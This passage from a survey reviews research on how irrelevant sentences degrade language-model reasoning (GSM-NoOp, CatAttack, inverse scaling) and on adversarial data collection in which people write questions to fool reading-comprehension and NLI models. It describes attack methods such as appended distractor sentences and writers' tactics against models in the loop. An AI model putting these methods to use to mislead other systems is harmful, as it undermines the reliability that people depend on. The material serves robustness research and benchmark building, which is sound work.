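Adding a single irrelevant sentence lowered the model's accuracy by 15 to 29 points. Part of this drop may come from the choice of problems, since they were selected for being solvable and any rewording could lower accuracy by a few points. But the topic of the sentence made a large difference. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 80.7% with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% with an on-topic one. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence's characters were connected to those in the problem (68.3%,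 compared with 76.6% when they were not). Using numbers similar in size to those in the problem had a smaller effect (70.2%, compared with 74.6%).

The model often used the irrelevant number, but it could also go wrong without using it. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so she spends $48 on soap in a year. Shi and colleagues added that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model then answered $96 because it counted one bar a month. With least-to-most prompting, it answered $960, using a calculation that applied the ten months to Maria.

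Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 original problems a method solved in every altered version. Chain of thought did this for 6% of the problems and least-to-most for 18%. A method can score low on this measure even if it solves most individual versions. The sample has about 40 versions of each problem, and a solver that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right only $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, of the time.

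Several simple measures improved accuracy. One was the instruction in the table, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Including an irrelevant sentence in the worked example helped about as much, raising chain-of-thought accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%. Neither measure noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary problems. Taking the majority of 20 answers helped most. With chain of thought and least-to-most prompting, the correct answer was among the 20 for 99.7% of problems, so the model could nearly always solve the altered problem but did not do so reliably.

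### Sentences that resemble a step: GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template in 50 ways. For their GSM-NoOp test, they added a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

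| Model | Without the added statement (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

These losses are mostly larger than those on GSM-IC, even though the models were newer. Worked examples, which had helped on GSM-IC, did little here. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the test question in the prompt, changing only the numbers and leaving out the added statement. Their main models' accuracy stayed within its normal variation, although some weaker models improved a lot. When the prompt instead contained eight solved problems with their own irrelevant statements, Llama 3 8B's accuracy did not change and Phi-3's fell slightly.

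Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the training problems contained little irrelevant information, so the models learned to convert every statement into an operation. For example, the models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. They conclude that the models match patterns and do not reason formally. However, the two strongest models by this measure, o1-preview and o1-mini, were early reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before answering. O1-preview lost only half as many points as GPT-4o.

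### Longer reasoning can make matters worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found cases where more reasoning made models worse at discarding irrelevant text. Each question in their simplest task lists two fruits you have, such as an apple and an orange, adds one to five distracting snippets about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have, so the answer is always 2.

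With little or no reasoning, all the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With Python code as the distractor, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the probability version and tended to improve with more reasoning on the Python version. When models failed, their reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractors. Gema and colleagues observed that models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt.

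The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set-up they asked for more or less reasoning. In the other they let the model choose, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. The most dramatic result, a fall in accuracy from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 with five distractors, comes from the second set-up, and R1 showed no such fall in the first. A response may be long because the model has already made a mistake, so the ranking cannot show that length caused the errors. The evidence is better for Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy fell in both set-ups.

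*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the same probability task. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. The model put far more weight on the distractor words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that the model was using the distractors, though this too is a correlation.

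Gema and colleagues also tested the reasoning models on GSM-IC and found that their accuracy stayed high as they reasoned for longer. By 2025, adding a single templated sentence to an easy problem no longer made it much harder for these models.

### Sentences that fit any problem

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) presents CatAttack, a method that became known for the claim that a remark about cats can make a model get a mathematics problem wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each problem until DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, with a limit of 20 attempts. This succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems V3 had solved. About 114 of the 574 rewrites also led the stronger R1 to a wrong answer. When people checked these, only 60% kept the original meaning, and about 80% of that group had caused real errors.

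Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences from the successes that would fit any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" The last is more a misleading hint than a stray fact. They then tried the sentences on 225 problems, using R1 and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

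| Appended sentence | R1's error rate, relative to baseline | Smaller model's error rate, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on saving | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| "Around 175?" | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

The cat sentence made no difference to R1 in these results, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The rate in the last row triples, from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three problems to about ten, but that row counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error. If 1.5% is R1's error rate on a single attempt, three independent attempts without any added sentence would produce at least one error $1 - 0.985^3$, or 4.4%, of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.3%, and its measured rate was 8.0%. The combined figures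 are therefore weak evidence that the sentences had any effect. The smaller increase for the advice and the hint taken separately is better evidence.

Rajeev and colleagues also measured answer length. With an appended sentence, the response was more than 1.5 times as long as the original in 28% of cases for R1, 26% for o1, 17% for o3-mini and 42% for the smaller Qwen model. It was more than four times as long in 5%, 1%, 3% and 15% of cases, respectively. Some of these responses would have been longer anyway, because a reasoning model's answers vary in length from one run to the next.

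### Error rates in 2026

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) is the broadest recent test, and it uses much harder problems. Akimitsu wrote sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems with one correct answer each, and a second version of each that adds an irrelevant passage that looks relevant. The passage typically adds 37 words to a problem of about 226. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation. A separate language model graded the answers, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

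The models solved 58.7% of the clean problems on average. The irrelevant passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by only 0.2 points, while the worst-affected model lost 27.3. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the loss caused by the irrelevant passage. The final answer followed from the written reasoning almost as often with the passage (84.6%) as without it (85.9%), so a reader who checked only for consistency would seldom notice the errors.

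Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because models that reason by default lost 11.4 percentage points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap is larger when measured as a share of the problems each group could otherwise solve. The reasoning models fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, losing about a sixth of their correct answers, while the others fell from 44.3% to 30.4%, losing nearly a third. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so neither comparison is conclusive. The test dates from August 2026, and its rates may not hold for models released later that year.

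Tests in Bangla also found large losses. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when problems included two irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), the most damaging distractors were quantities belonging to someone or something other than the subject of the question. Reasoning models did best but still lost 14 to 20 points. They generated about 3,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 600 for standard models, but this difference is due to reasoning in general, not the distractors. Evidence on whether distractors increase computation is mixed. Gema and colleagues found that more distractors led to longer reasoning, while Akimitsu reports no increase in resource use.

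The similarity of irrelevant text to the problem can matter more than its amount. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) surrounded a target problem with other complete problems and varied their number and similarity separately. They averaged the results over five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy in mathematics held up fairly well as they added problems, but fell when the extra problems shared the target's topic and required a different operation. It fell much further, from 89.5% to 55.1%, when they shuffled the sentences of all the problems together. A model must then identify which sentences belong to the target problem before it can ignore the rest.

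The amount of misleading text matters more in very long prompts, though the first few misleading passages cause most of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions with up to 128,000 tokens of surrounding text. At that length, accuracy was 87.0% when all the filler was easy to dismiss, 72.5% when a tenth of it was hard distractors, and 62.0% when all of it was. At 4,000 tokens, replacing all the easy filler with hard distractors lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points.

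Some remedies involve more than changing the prompt. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of reasoning steps, which let them control where the distractors went. Irrelevant text affected both the model's choice of steps and its arithmetic. Training on strong distractors improved accuracy both on problems like those in training and on different ones. *EXCISE* (2026) tries to block the distracting sentence in a medical question by choosing the one whose removal most weakens the model's current answer. In cases where a distractor had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the method blocked that distractor 54% to 80% of the time when the question also contained one harmless irrelevant remark. Because it can block the wrong sentence, the method could also remove a symptom that matters.

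### The objection from conversational relevance

All these tests count using the extra fact as an error. But people usually mention things for a reason, so a reader who assumes that every stated fact matters is following an ordinary rule of conversation. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes the standard versions of this rule. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers are relevant and give neither too little information nor too much. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued that a message carries a presumption that it is worth the effort of processing. School problems mostly follow these rules, so the mention of five small kiwis may look like a hint not to count them.

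In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people write mathematics for other people, and that even choices with no logical effect give the reader information. They suggest that some apparent brittleness in language models, including sensitivity to extraneous information, may be useful. In their experiment, GPT-4o turned equations into word problems and then tried to recover the equations. It recovered the original form 52% of the time and the logically equivalent reversed form only 0.2% of the time, so the wording had preserved a distinction that makes no algebraic difference. This shows that models respond to such cues, but the experiment did not test irrelevant facts.

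A model is often right to use the surrounding text. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When the prompt was preceded by a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, the model's top completions included "Spanish". The added sentence made it clear that the writer wanted the name of a language, even though it did not contain the answer.

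This excuses the errors on some items more than others. One GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The "if" ties the donation to the question, and a careful person might well leave those items out too.

Another item asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The listed prices are current and add up to $291. The o1-preview model took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is last year's total. The objection fails here because even a reader who mistook the listed prices for last year's would have to raise them to find what Liam pays now. The kiwi problem is an intermediate case, and nobody could plausibly intend a neighbour's shampoo to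 affect the price of Maria's soap.

If the objection is right and models use the extra fact only because they assume the writer included it for a reason, then telling them they may ignore irrelevant information should remove most of the errors. In Shi and colleagues' chain-of-thought tests, this instruction recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 lost points for one model and 2.9 of 11.6 for the other, about a quarter in both cases. Later models follow instructions better and might recover more. The fruit-counting results also count against the objection, since Claude Opus 4 gave the intended answer when it reasoned briefly and stopped doing so only when it reasoned for longer. The objection is strongest for Akimitsu's economics problems, because exam questions at that level seldom include an irrelevant paragraph. Akimitsu shares the problem texts only on request, to keep them out of training data, so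 others cannot easily judge how natural the misreading would be.

Human scores on the same problems would be the most useful comparison, but few exist. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies, published between 1979 and 2002, in which irrelevant information made some children and even adults worse at solving problems. Boguraev and colleagues mention research on children who learn to add all the numbers whenever a problem contains the words "in total". People evidently make this kind of mistake too, but neither Shi and colleagues nor Mirzadeh and colleagues report how often people make it on the altered problems, and Rajeev and colleagues assume that people would ignore the sentence about cats. The closest human control is still Jia and Liang's from 2017, in which people's scores fell by only a few points, but it used reading passages, not arithmetic.

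## Questions written by people to fool a reading-comprehension model

A model can learn to reject distractors that a program writes. People are harder to anticipate, as Rajpurkar and colleagues found when they compared rule-generated and human-written unanswerable questions. People can also change tactics if they can see that an attempt has failed.

In adversarial data collection, writers see immediately whether a live model got their example wrong. Researchers call this model the "model in the loop." In standard data collection, people write examples with no model present, as SQuAD's crowdworkers did.

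### Writing, labelling and filtering

Active learning also pairs people with a model, but the people only label examples. The model selects these from an unlabelled pool, often choosing those for which its predictions are least certain. *Models in the Loop* points out that annotators therefore have no choice in what they label. In adversarial data collection, people write each example themselves.

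In adversarial filtering, a program goes through a finished dataset and removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The right ending normally comes from the video's captions, while a language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question. Machine-written text has a recognisable style, so a classifier might have found the real ending without understanding the scene. Zellers and colleagues removed most of these stylistic clues in four steps.

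1. Give each question nine of its 1,023 candidates.
2. Split the questions at random and train a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other 20%, find candidates that the classifier rates below the real ending, and replace two of them with candidates it rates higher.
4. Repeat with a new random split.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and choice of words. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then removed gibberish and endings that seemed better than the real one. People answered 88% of the final questions correctly, while the best system in the original tests scored below 60%. BERT came out two months later and nearly matched the human score.

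*HellaSwag* (2019), a follow-up to SWAG, contrasts adversarial filtering with attacks like AddSent. Jia and Liang made only the test questions harder, whereas adversarial filtering makes the whole dataset hard, however it is split into training and test sets.

SWAG's method needs a surplus of machine-written candidates and a newly trained model at every step. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper version, AFLite, which works on any finished dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied it in detail in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and used the model to turn each remaining example into a fixed list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple linear classifiers on random subsets and tests each one on the examples left out of its training. The predictability score of example $i$ is

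$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}$$

where only classifiers that did not train on $i$ count. The program deletes the examples with the highest scores and starts again, until too few examples exceed a threshold or the dataset reaches its target size.

On SNLI, this filtering cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000 and RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. A random subset of the same size gave 88.3%, so the loss of data explains little of the drop. RoBERTa's accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the third expected from guessing, so some artifacts survived. A milder filter, which kept 182,000 pairs, helped on HANS, a test for models that rely on shared words and phrases, and raised accuracy on one part of it from 28.2% to 46.3%.

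RoBERTa depended on artifacts less than the 30-point drop suggests. The filter used RoBERTa's own representations to identify easy examples, and RoBERTa scored 78.9% when Le Bras and colleagues filtered with an older model instead. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard examples that are simply easy. Filtering also cannot add anything the original writers never thought of.

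### Early contests and datasets

Editing existing examples gives people more freedom than filtering does. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes an early contest of this kind, *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*. "Builders" supplied systems that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. "Breakers" slightly changed review sentences, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. For example, a breaker could change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", since a crude system might treat "mad" as a complaint.

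Each of the six systems failed on 24% to 29% of the pairs, according to the breakers' own labels, some of which the organisers found questionable. In one pair that every system failed on, a breaker changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" in a sentence that still called the film bizarre and sometimes repulsive, and labelled the result positive. The breakers had seen the systems' output on other sentences but could not test their own sentences on the systems while writing.

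In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) had Quizbowl enthusiasts write questions while interacting with a live model. Quizbowl is a trivia contest in which each question is a paragraph of clues, ordered from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As the writers typed, the screen showed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. Writers could win prizes for questions used in live matches.

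In a worked example, a writer starts a question about Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed the composer some pieces. The system answers correctly at once, because Pohl's name is on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaces the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system answers Chopin. Later the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" reveals the answer, so the writer translates it into German.

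The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against a search system that matched words with stored text and 406 against a neural network. Experienced players then answered sixty of the new questions and sixty ordinary championship questions, and got 89.7% of the new ones and 84.2% of the ordinary ones right. That difference could be due to chance, so the new questions were no harder for people, but they were harder for machines, including some the writers had never seen. The accuracy of one such network fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on the first round of questions, all written against the search system. Questions written against the neural network had little effect on the search system's accuracy. In a live match on the new questions, the best Quizbowl system of the time lost 300–30 to a team of strong players, after beating a comparable team 475–200 on ordinary questions in 2017.

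Wallace and colleagues sorted 100 of the questions by what made them difficult. Paraphrase was a factor in 38% of them and multi-step reasoning in 25%. Another 26% contained clues missing from the systems' training data, which shows a gap in knowledge more than a failure to understand language.

Two reading-comprehension datasets then applied the idea more strictly, letting crowdworkers submit only questions that the model got wrong. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran BiDAF in the background while workers wrote 96,567 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. A task paid $5 for at least twelve questions, or about $10 an hour for a trained worker. One passage mentions a painting that sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. Asked for the difference, BiDAF answered "$16.3 million". BiDAF can only copy text from the passage, so almost any question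 that needed a calculation would have beaten it. The best existing system scored 32.7 F1 on DROP, compared with 96.4 for experts.

Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) used BERT in the same way for *Quoref*, a set of 24,000 questions about coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). One passage says that Emperor Basil I "excelled at it", and the reader has to work out which game "it" refers to. In a sample of 100 questions, 78 required resolving such a reference.

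Quoref's questions were selected so that BERT failed all of them, but BERT scored 66.4 F1 after training on Quoref. Part of the improvement may have come from a new shortcut. The answer was the first or most frequent name in the passage for 51% of the questions BERT got right, compared with 12% of those it got wrong. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) later concluded that high scores on Quoref do not necessarily show skill at coreference. A model in the loop helps writers avoid the shortcuts it already uses, but not those that a model could learn from the new data.

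### The "Beat the AI" experiment

DROP and Quoref limited workers to certain kinds of question. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) accepted any question about a SQuAD passage, as long as the text contained a single answer. They ran the experiment three times, once each with BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in the loop, all trained on SQuAD. Each run produced 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions. The runs were separate, and no model was retrained on the new questions and then used to collect more, as happens in multi-round collection.

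The loop works as follows.

1. A worker reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model receives the passage and the question and predicts an answer.
3. The program computes the F1 score between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again.
4. Otherwise the worker wins, and the question goes forward for checking.

The threshold allows for harmless differences in where an answer ends. For example, answering "New York City" instead of "New York" gives an F1 of 80%.

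Workers received $2 for a task of up to five questions that fooled the model, or $10 to $13 an hour at the average completion times. Of 1,386 people who completed the training exercise, 752 qualified. Bartolo and colleagues then read samples of everyone's work, disqualified 99 workers because too many of their questions were poor, and discarded all the data from those workers.

At least three other workers answered each question in the development and test sets. Bartolo and colleagues kept a question if at least one of these answers matched the writer's. The training questions did not go through this check, so some probably have wrong or debatable answers. The whole project cost about $27,000.

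| Model in the loop | Model's F1 on SQuAD | Fooling rate, before checks by other people (%) | Average time per task | Questions that passed the answer check (%) | Human F1 on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4 | 9 min 12 s | 88.0 | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1 | 12 min 2 s | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0 | 11 min 26 s | 82.6 | 73.7 |

Crowdworkers fooled even RoBERTa, which scored above the human level on SQuAD, on 44% of attempts. The true rate is somewhat lower, since about one in six questions written against RoBERTa failed the later check. Human scores also fell as the model got stronger. Questions that nobody else could answer had already been removed, so they can't explain the fall. But a question was kept if one person in three agreed with the writer, so the remaining questions may have been more ambiguous as well as harder.

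### How the questions changed

The new questions had less wording in common with the passage than SQuAD's did. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the questions written against BiDAF and 2.0 in those written against RoBERTa. Workers saw advice in the interface to avoid words from the paragraph, but SQuAD's workers had received similar advice, so writing against a live model probably caused the drop.

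Bartolo and colleagues also classified 100 questions from each dataset by the skills they require. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of those written against BiDAF. Questions involving paraphrase, outside knowledge or several steps of inference were more common in the adversarial datasets, especially those written against the stronger models. One such question was "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" The passage names the husband of the painter Tamara de Lempicka in one sentence and mentions Art Deco in the next, so the reader has to connect the two. Workers also asked fewer questions whose answers were dates, names or numbers, since such questions were easy for models of the time.

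Each model's weaknesses affected the questions people wrote. Comparisons, such as which of two people won an election first, made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF, but 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues think BiDAF was worse at comparisons, so workers who tried one were more likely to fool it.

### Training on the questions

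Bartolo and colleagues next trained new models on each collection and, for a fair comparison, on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten training runs. Its last two columns cover questions from DROP and from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, limited to those with a single answer in the passage.

| RoBERTa's training data | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
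|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| 10,000 written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| 10,000 written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| 10,000 written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 | – | – |
| All of SQuAD, plus those against BiDAF | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | – | – |
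| All of SQuAD, plus those against BERT | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 | – | – |
| All of SQuAD, plus those against RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 | – | – |

Training RoBERTa only on adversarial questions lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD from 82.8 to 80.0, 75.1 or 72.1, with larger drops when the model in the loop was stronger, probably because questions written against a stronger model are less like SQuAD's. When Bartolo and colleagues added the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions, the loss disappeared and the gains on adversarial questions remained.

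Questions written to fool a weak model also helped train a stronger one. Training on questions written against BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on the hardest test from 22.1 to 39.9, almost as much as training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. This matters because the money spent on a dataset would be wasted if the data became useless once a better model appeared. BiDAF itself did not benefit, scoring 11.6 on the questions written against it after training on such questions, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary SQuAD questions.

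The results on other datasets are encouraging but limited. The large gains on DROP are partly due to its similarity to the adversarial questions, since DROP's workers also wrote against BiDAF and 60% of the DROP questions in the sample involved comparisons. Natural Questions is a better test because no model was used in collecting it. RoBERTa's score there rose four points with the questions written against BiDAF and less than one with those written against BERT, and fell about one with those written against RoBERTa. *Models in the Loop* notes that Kaushik and colleagues later disputed whether adversarial data helps on ordinary test sets.

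### The same model, trained again

Each model in the loop scored zero exact match on the questions written to fool it, because the rules excluded every question it answered correctly. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The retrained copies of BERT got 19.7% of the development questions and 18.9% of the test questions exactly right. RoBERTa scored about 16% on both sets and BiDAF about 11%.

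So nearly a fifth of the questions that fooled BERT did so because of chance in one training run. A score of zero on these questions is weak evidence about BERT as a type of model, and using them to compare the model in the loop with any other model is unfair to the model in the loop.

Retraining alone also accounts for part of the improvement that adversarial questions appear to bring. The original RoBERTa model scored 5.9 F1 on the test questions written to fool it. A RoBERTa trained on SQuAD plus the questions written against the original scored 45.9, which is 40 points higher. But new copies trained on SQuAD alone scored 26.7, so only about 19 of the 40 points came from the adversarial questions. Bartolo and colleagues suggest putting several models in the loop, so that writers have less reason to exploit the quirks of one.

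Some weaknesses were specific to one type of model. After training on SQuAD and all three collections, BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on the questions written to fool RoBERTa (54.2 to 52.7), and RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on those written to fool BERT (65.1 to 62.2). With the same training, RoBERTa reached 74.1 on the questions written to fool BiDAF, within five points of the human score, so that test was already close to obsolete by 2020.

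### What the writers found

By 2022 the work had become much slower. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their own experience as writers. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. For a shared task, they wrote 100 questions against one of the best question-answering models of the time, and the system scored 45 as successes before anyone verified them. Working alone, they needed almost 26 minutes per success. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined time, partly because they disagreed about what would fool the model. With practice, the solo success rate rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth.

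Romero Diaz and colleagues also found a flaw in the 40% rule. In one question, they asked what a film producer was working on. The answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model gave only the title of the first film. With articles ignored, these two answers have an F1 of 80%, the same as "New York" and "New York City", so the system counted the model as correct. They found ten such cases among their 100 questions. The rule then affected how they wrote questions, as they began to exploit the model's tendency to give short answers by asking for "full" ones.

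Questions about names and dates rarely fooled the model, even when the passage contained several other names that might have distracted it. BiDAF had failed on this kind of distraction in 2017. Questions that asked for both "what" and "why", or drew on separate parts of the passage, worked better. But many of the successful questions were unnatural. One begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and continues for another 17 words. Romero Diaz and colleagues doubt that such questions would come up in practice, and suggest that platforms also score how natural a question sounds.

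### Software that suggests questions

*Models in the Loop* tried to make the work faster by giving writers a second model. This "generative annotation assistant" was a version of BART, a text-generating network, trained to write a question for a given passage and answer. Writers could accept its suggestion, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some versions, the assistant also suggested the answer.

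The experiment compared twenty ways of collecting data, with 2,000 verified questions for each. Three other workers checked each question. The model in the loop was an ELECTRA already trained on the "Beat the AI" questions and similar machine-written ones. Workers earned a bonus for each verified question that fooled it, but they were not required to fool it. The assistant offered the questions to which it gave the highest probability, those on which ELECTRA's answer was furthest from the intended one, or those on which ELECTRA was least certain.

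The table shows four of the twenty settings. In the last two settings, the assistant was trained on the "Beat the AI" questions and also suggested answers. The last two columns give the F1 scores of a new ELECTRA model trained on each set of 2,000 questions. MRQA is a collection of question-answering datasets from various sources.

| Setting | Median time per question (s) | Verified fooling rate (%) | Time per verified success (min) | F1 on questions written against BERT | F1 on MRQA |
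|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard collection | 57.2 | 0.63 | 192 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86 | 81 | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, likely suggestions | 38.5 | 5.63 | 16 | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial, suggestions ELECTRA gets wrong | 44.2 | 9.46 | 11 | 36.2 | 55.2 |

The 1.86% rate is far below those in "Beat the AI" because the model was stronger, workers could submit questions that failed to fool it, and only verified successes counted. With the assistant, people worked faster and fooled the model up to five times as often.

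The benefit for training is less clear. The assistant raised scores by up to six points on questions written against BERT, but it had been trained on similar questions. Assistants trained only on SQuAD lowered the same score to between 27.7 and 31.1. On MRQA, none of the fifteen assisted adversarial settings matched the 58.8 achieved with questions written without help. The setting whose suggestions fooled the model most often was among the worst, so a higher fooling rate did not mean better training data.

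Language models have since done more of the writing. In *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?*, Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023) mention these assistants alongside a newer NLI dataset, for which GPT-3 generated examples and people evaluated them. They report that models trained on that dataset were more effective.

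## Three rounds of adversarial natural language inference

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected a natural language inference dataset, ANLI, in three rounds. After each of the first two, they trained a new model on what the writers had produced and had writers try to fool it in the next round, a step that "Beat the AI" did not include. They wanted a benchmark that would outlast its predecessors, since researchers could run another round whenever models caught up. This idea later led to a permanent platform for such tests.

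### One example, from writer to dataset

Each crowdworker received a short passage as the premise and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model was meant to label differently. The instructions described the three labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither.

In one example from round 2, the passage explains that people use melee weapons to fight at close quarters, whereas ranged weapons work from further away. The target label was contradiction.

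1. The writer typed "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
2. The model chose entailment, and the screen showed the probability it gave to each label. If it had chosen contradiction, the writer would have had to try again, up to a limit of ten attempts (five in round 1).
3. The writer explained the mistake: melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat.
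4. Two other workers, the verifiers, labelled the pair. One chose contradiction and the other neutral.
5. A third verifier broke the tie by choosing contradiction, and the pair went into the development set.

The neutral vote is understandable, because the passage says how people use these weapons and not what they are good for.

Where an example ended up depended on the model and the verifiers.

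| Outcome | Destination |
|---|---|
| The model was right | Training set, with no check by other people |
| The model was wrong, and two verifiers confirmed the writer's label | Training, development or test set |
| The model was wrong, and two verifiers agreed on a different label | Training set |
| The model was wrong, and the verifiers reached no agreement | Discarded |

The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors by the model in the loop. Judging by the error rates, fewer than a tenth of the training examples are confirmed errors, and the model answered more than four-fifths of them correctly. Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers for the test set, so that a model could not do well there just by learning the habits of the writers in its training data. Pay rose with each round, and writers earned a bonus for every confirmed error.

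### The models and their texts

| Round | Model in the loop | Its training data | Source of the premises | Training / development / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
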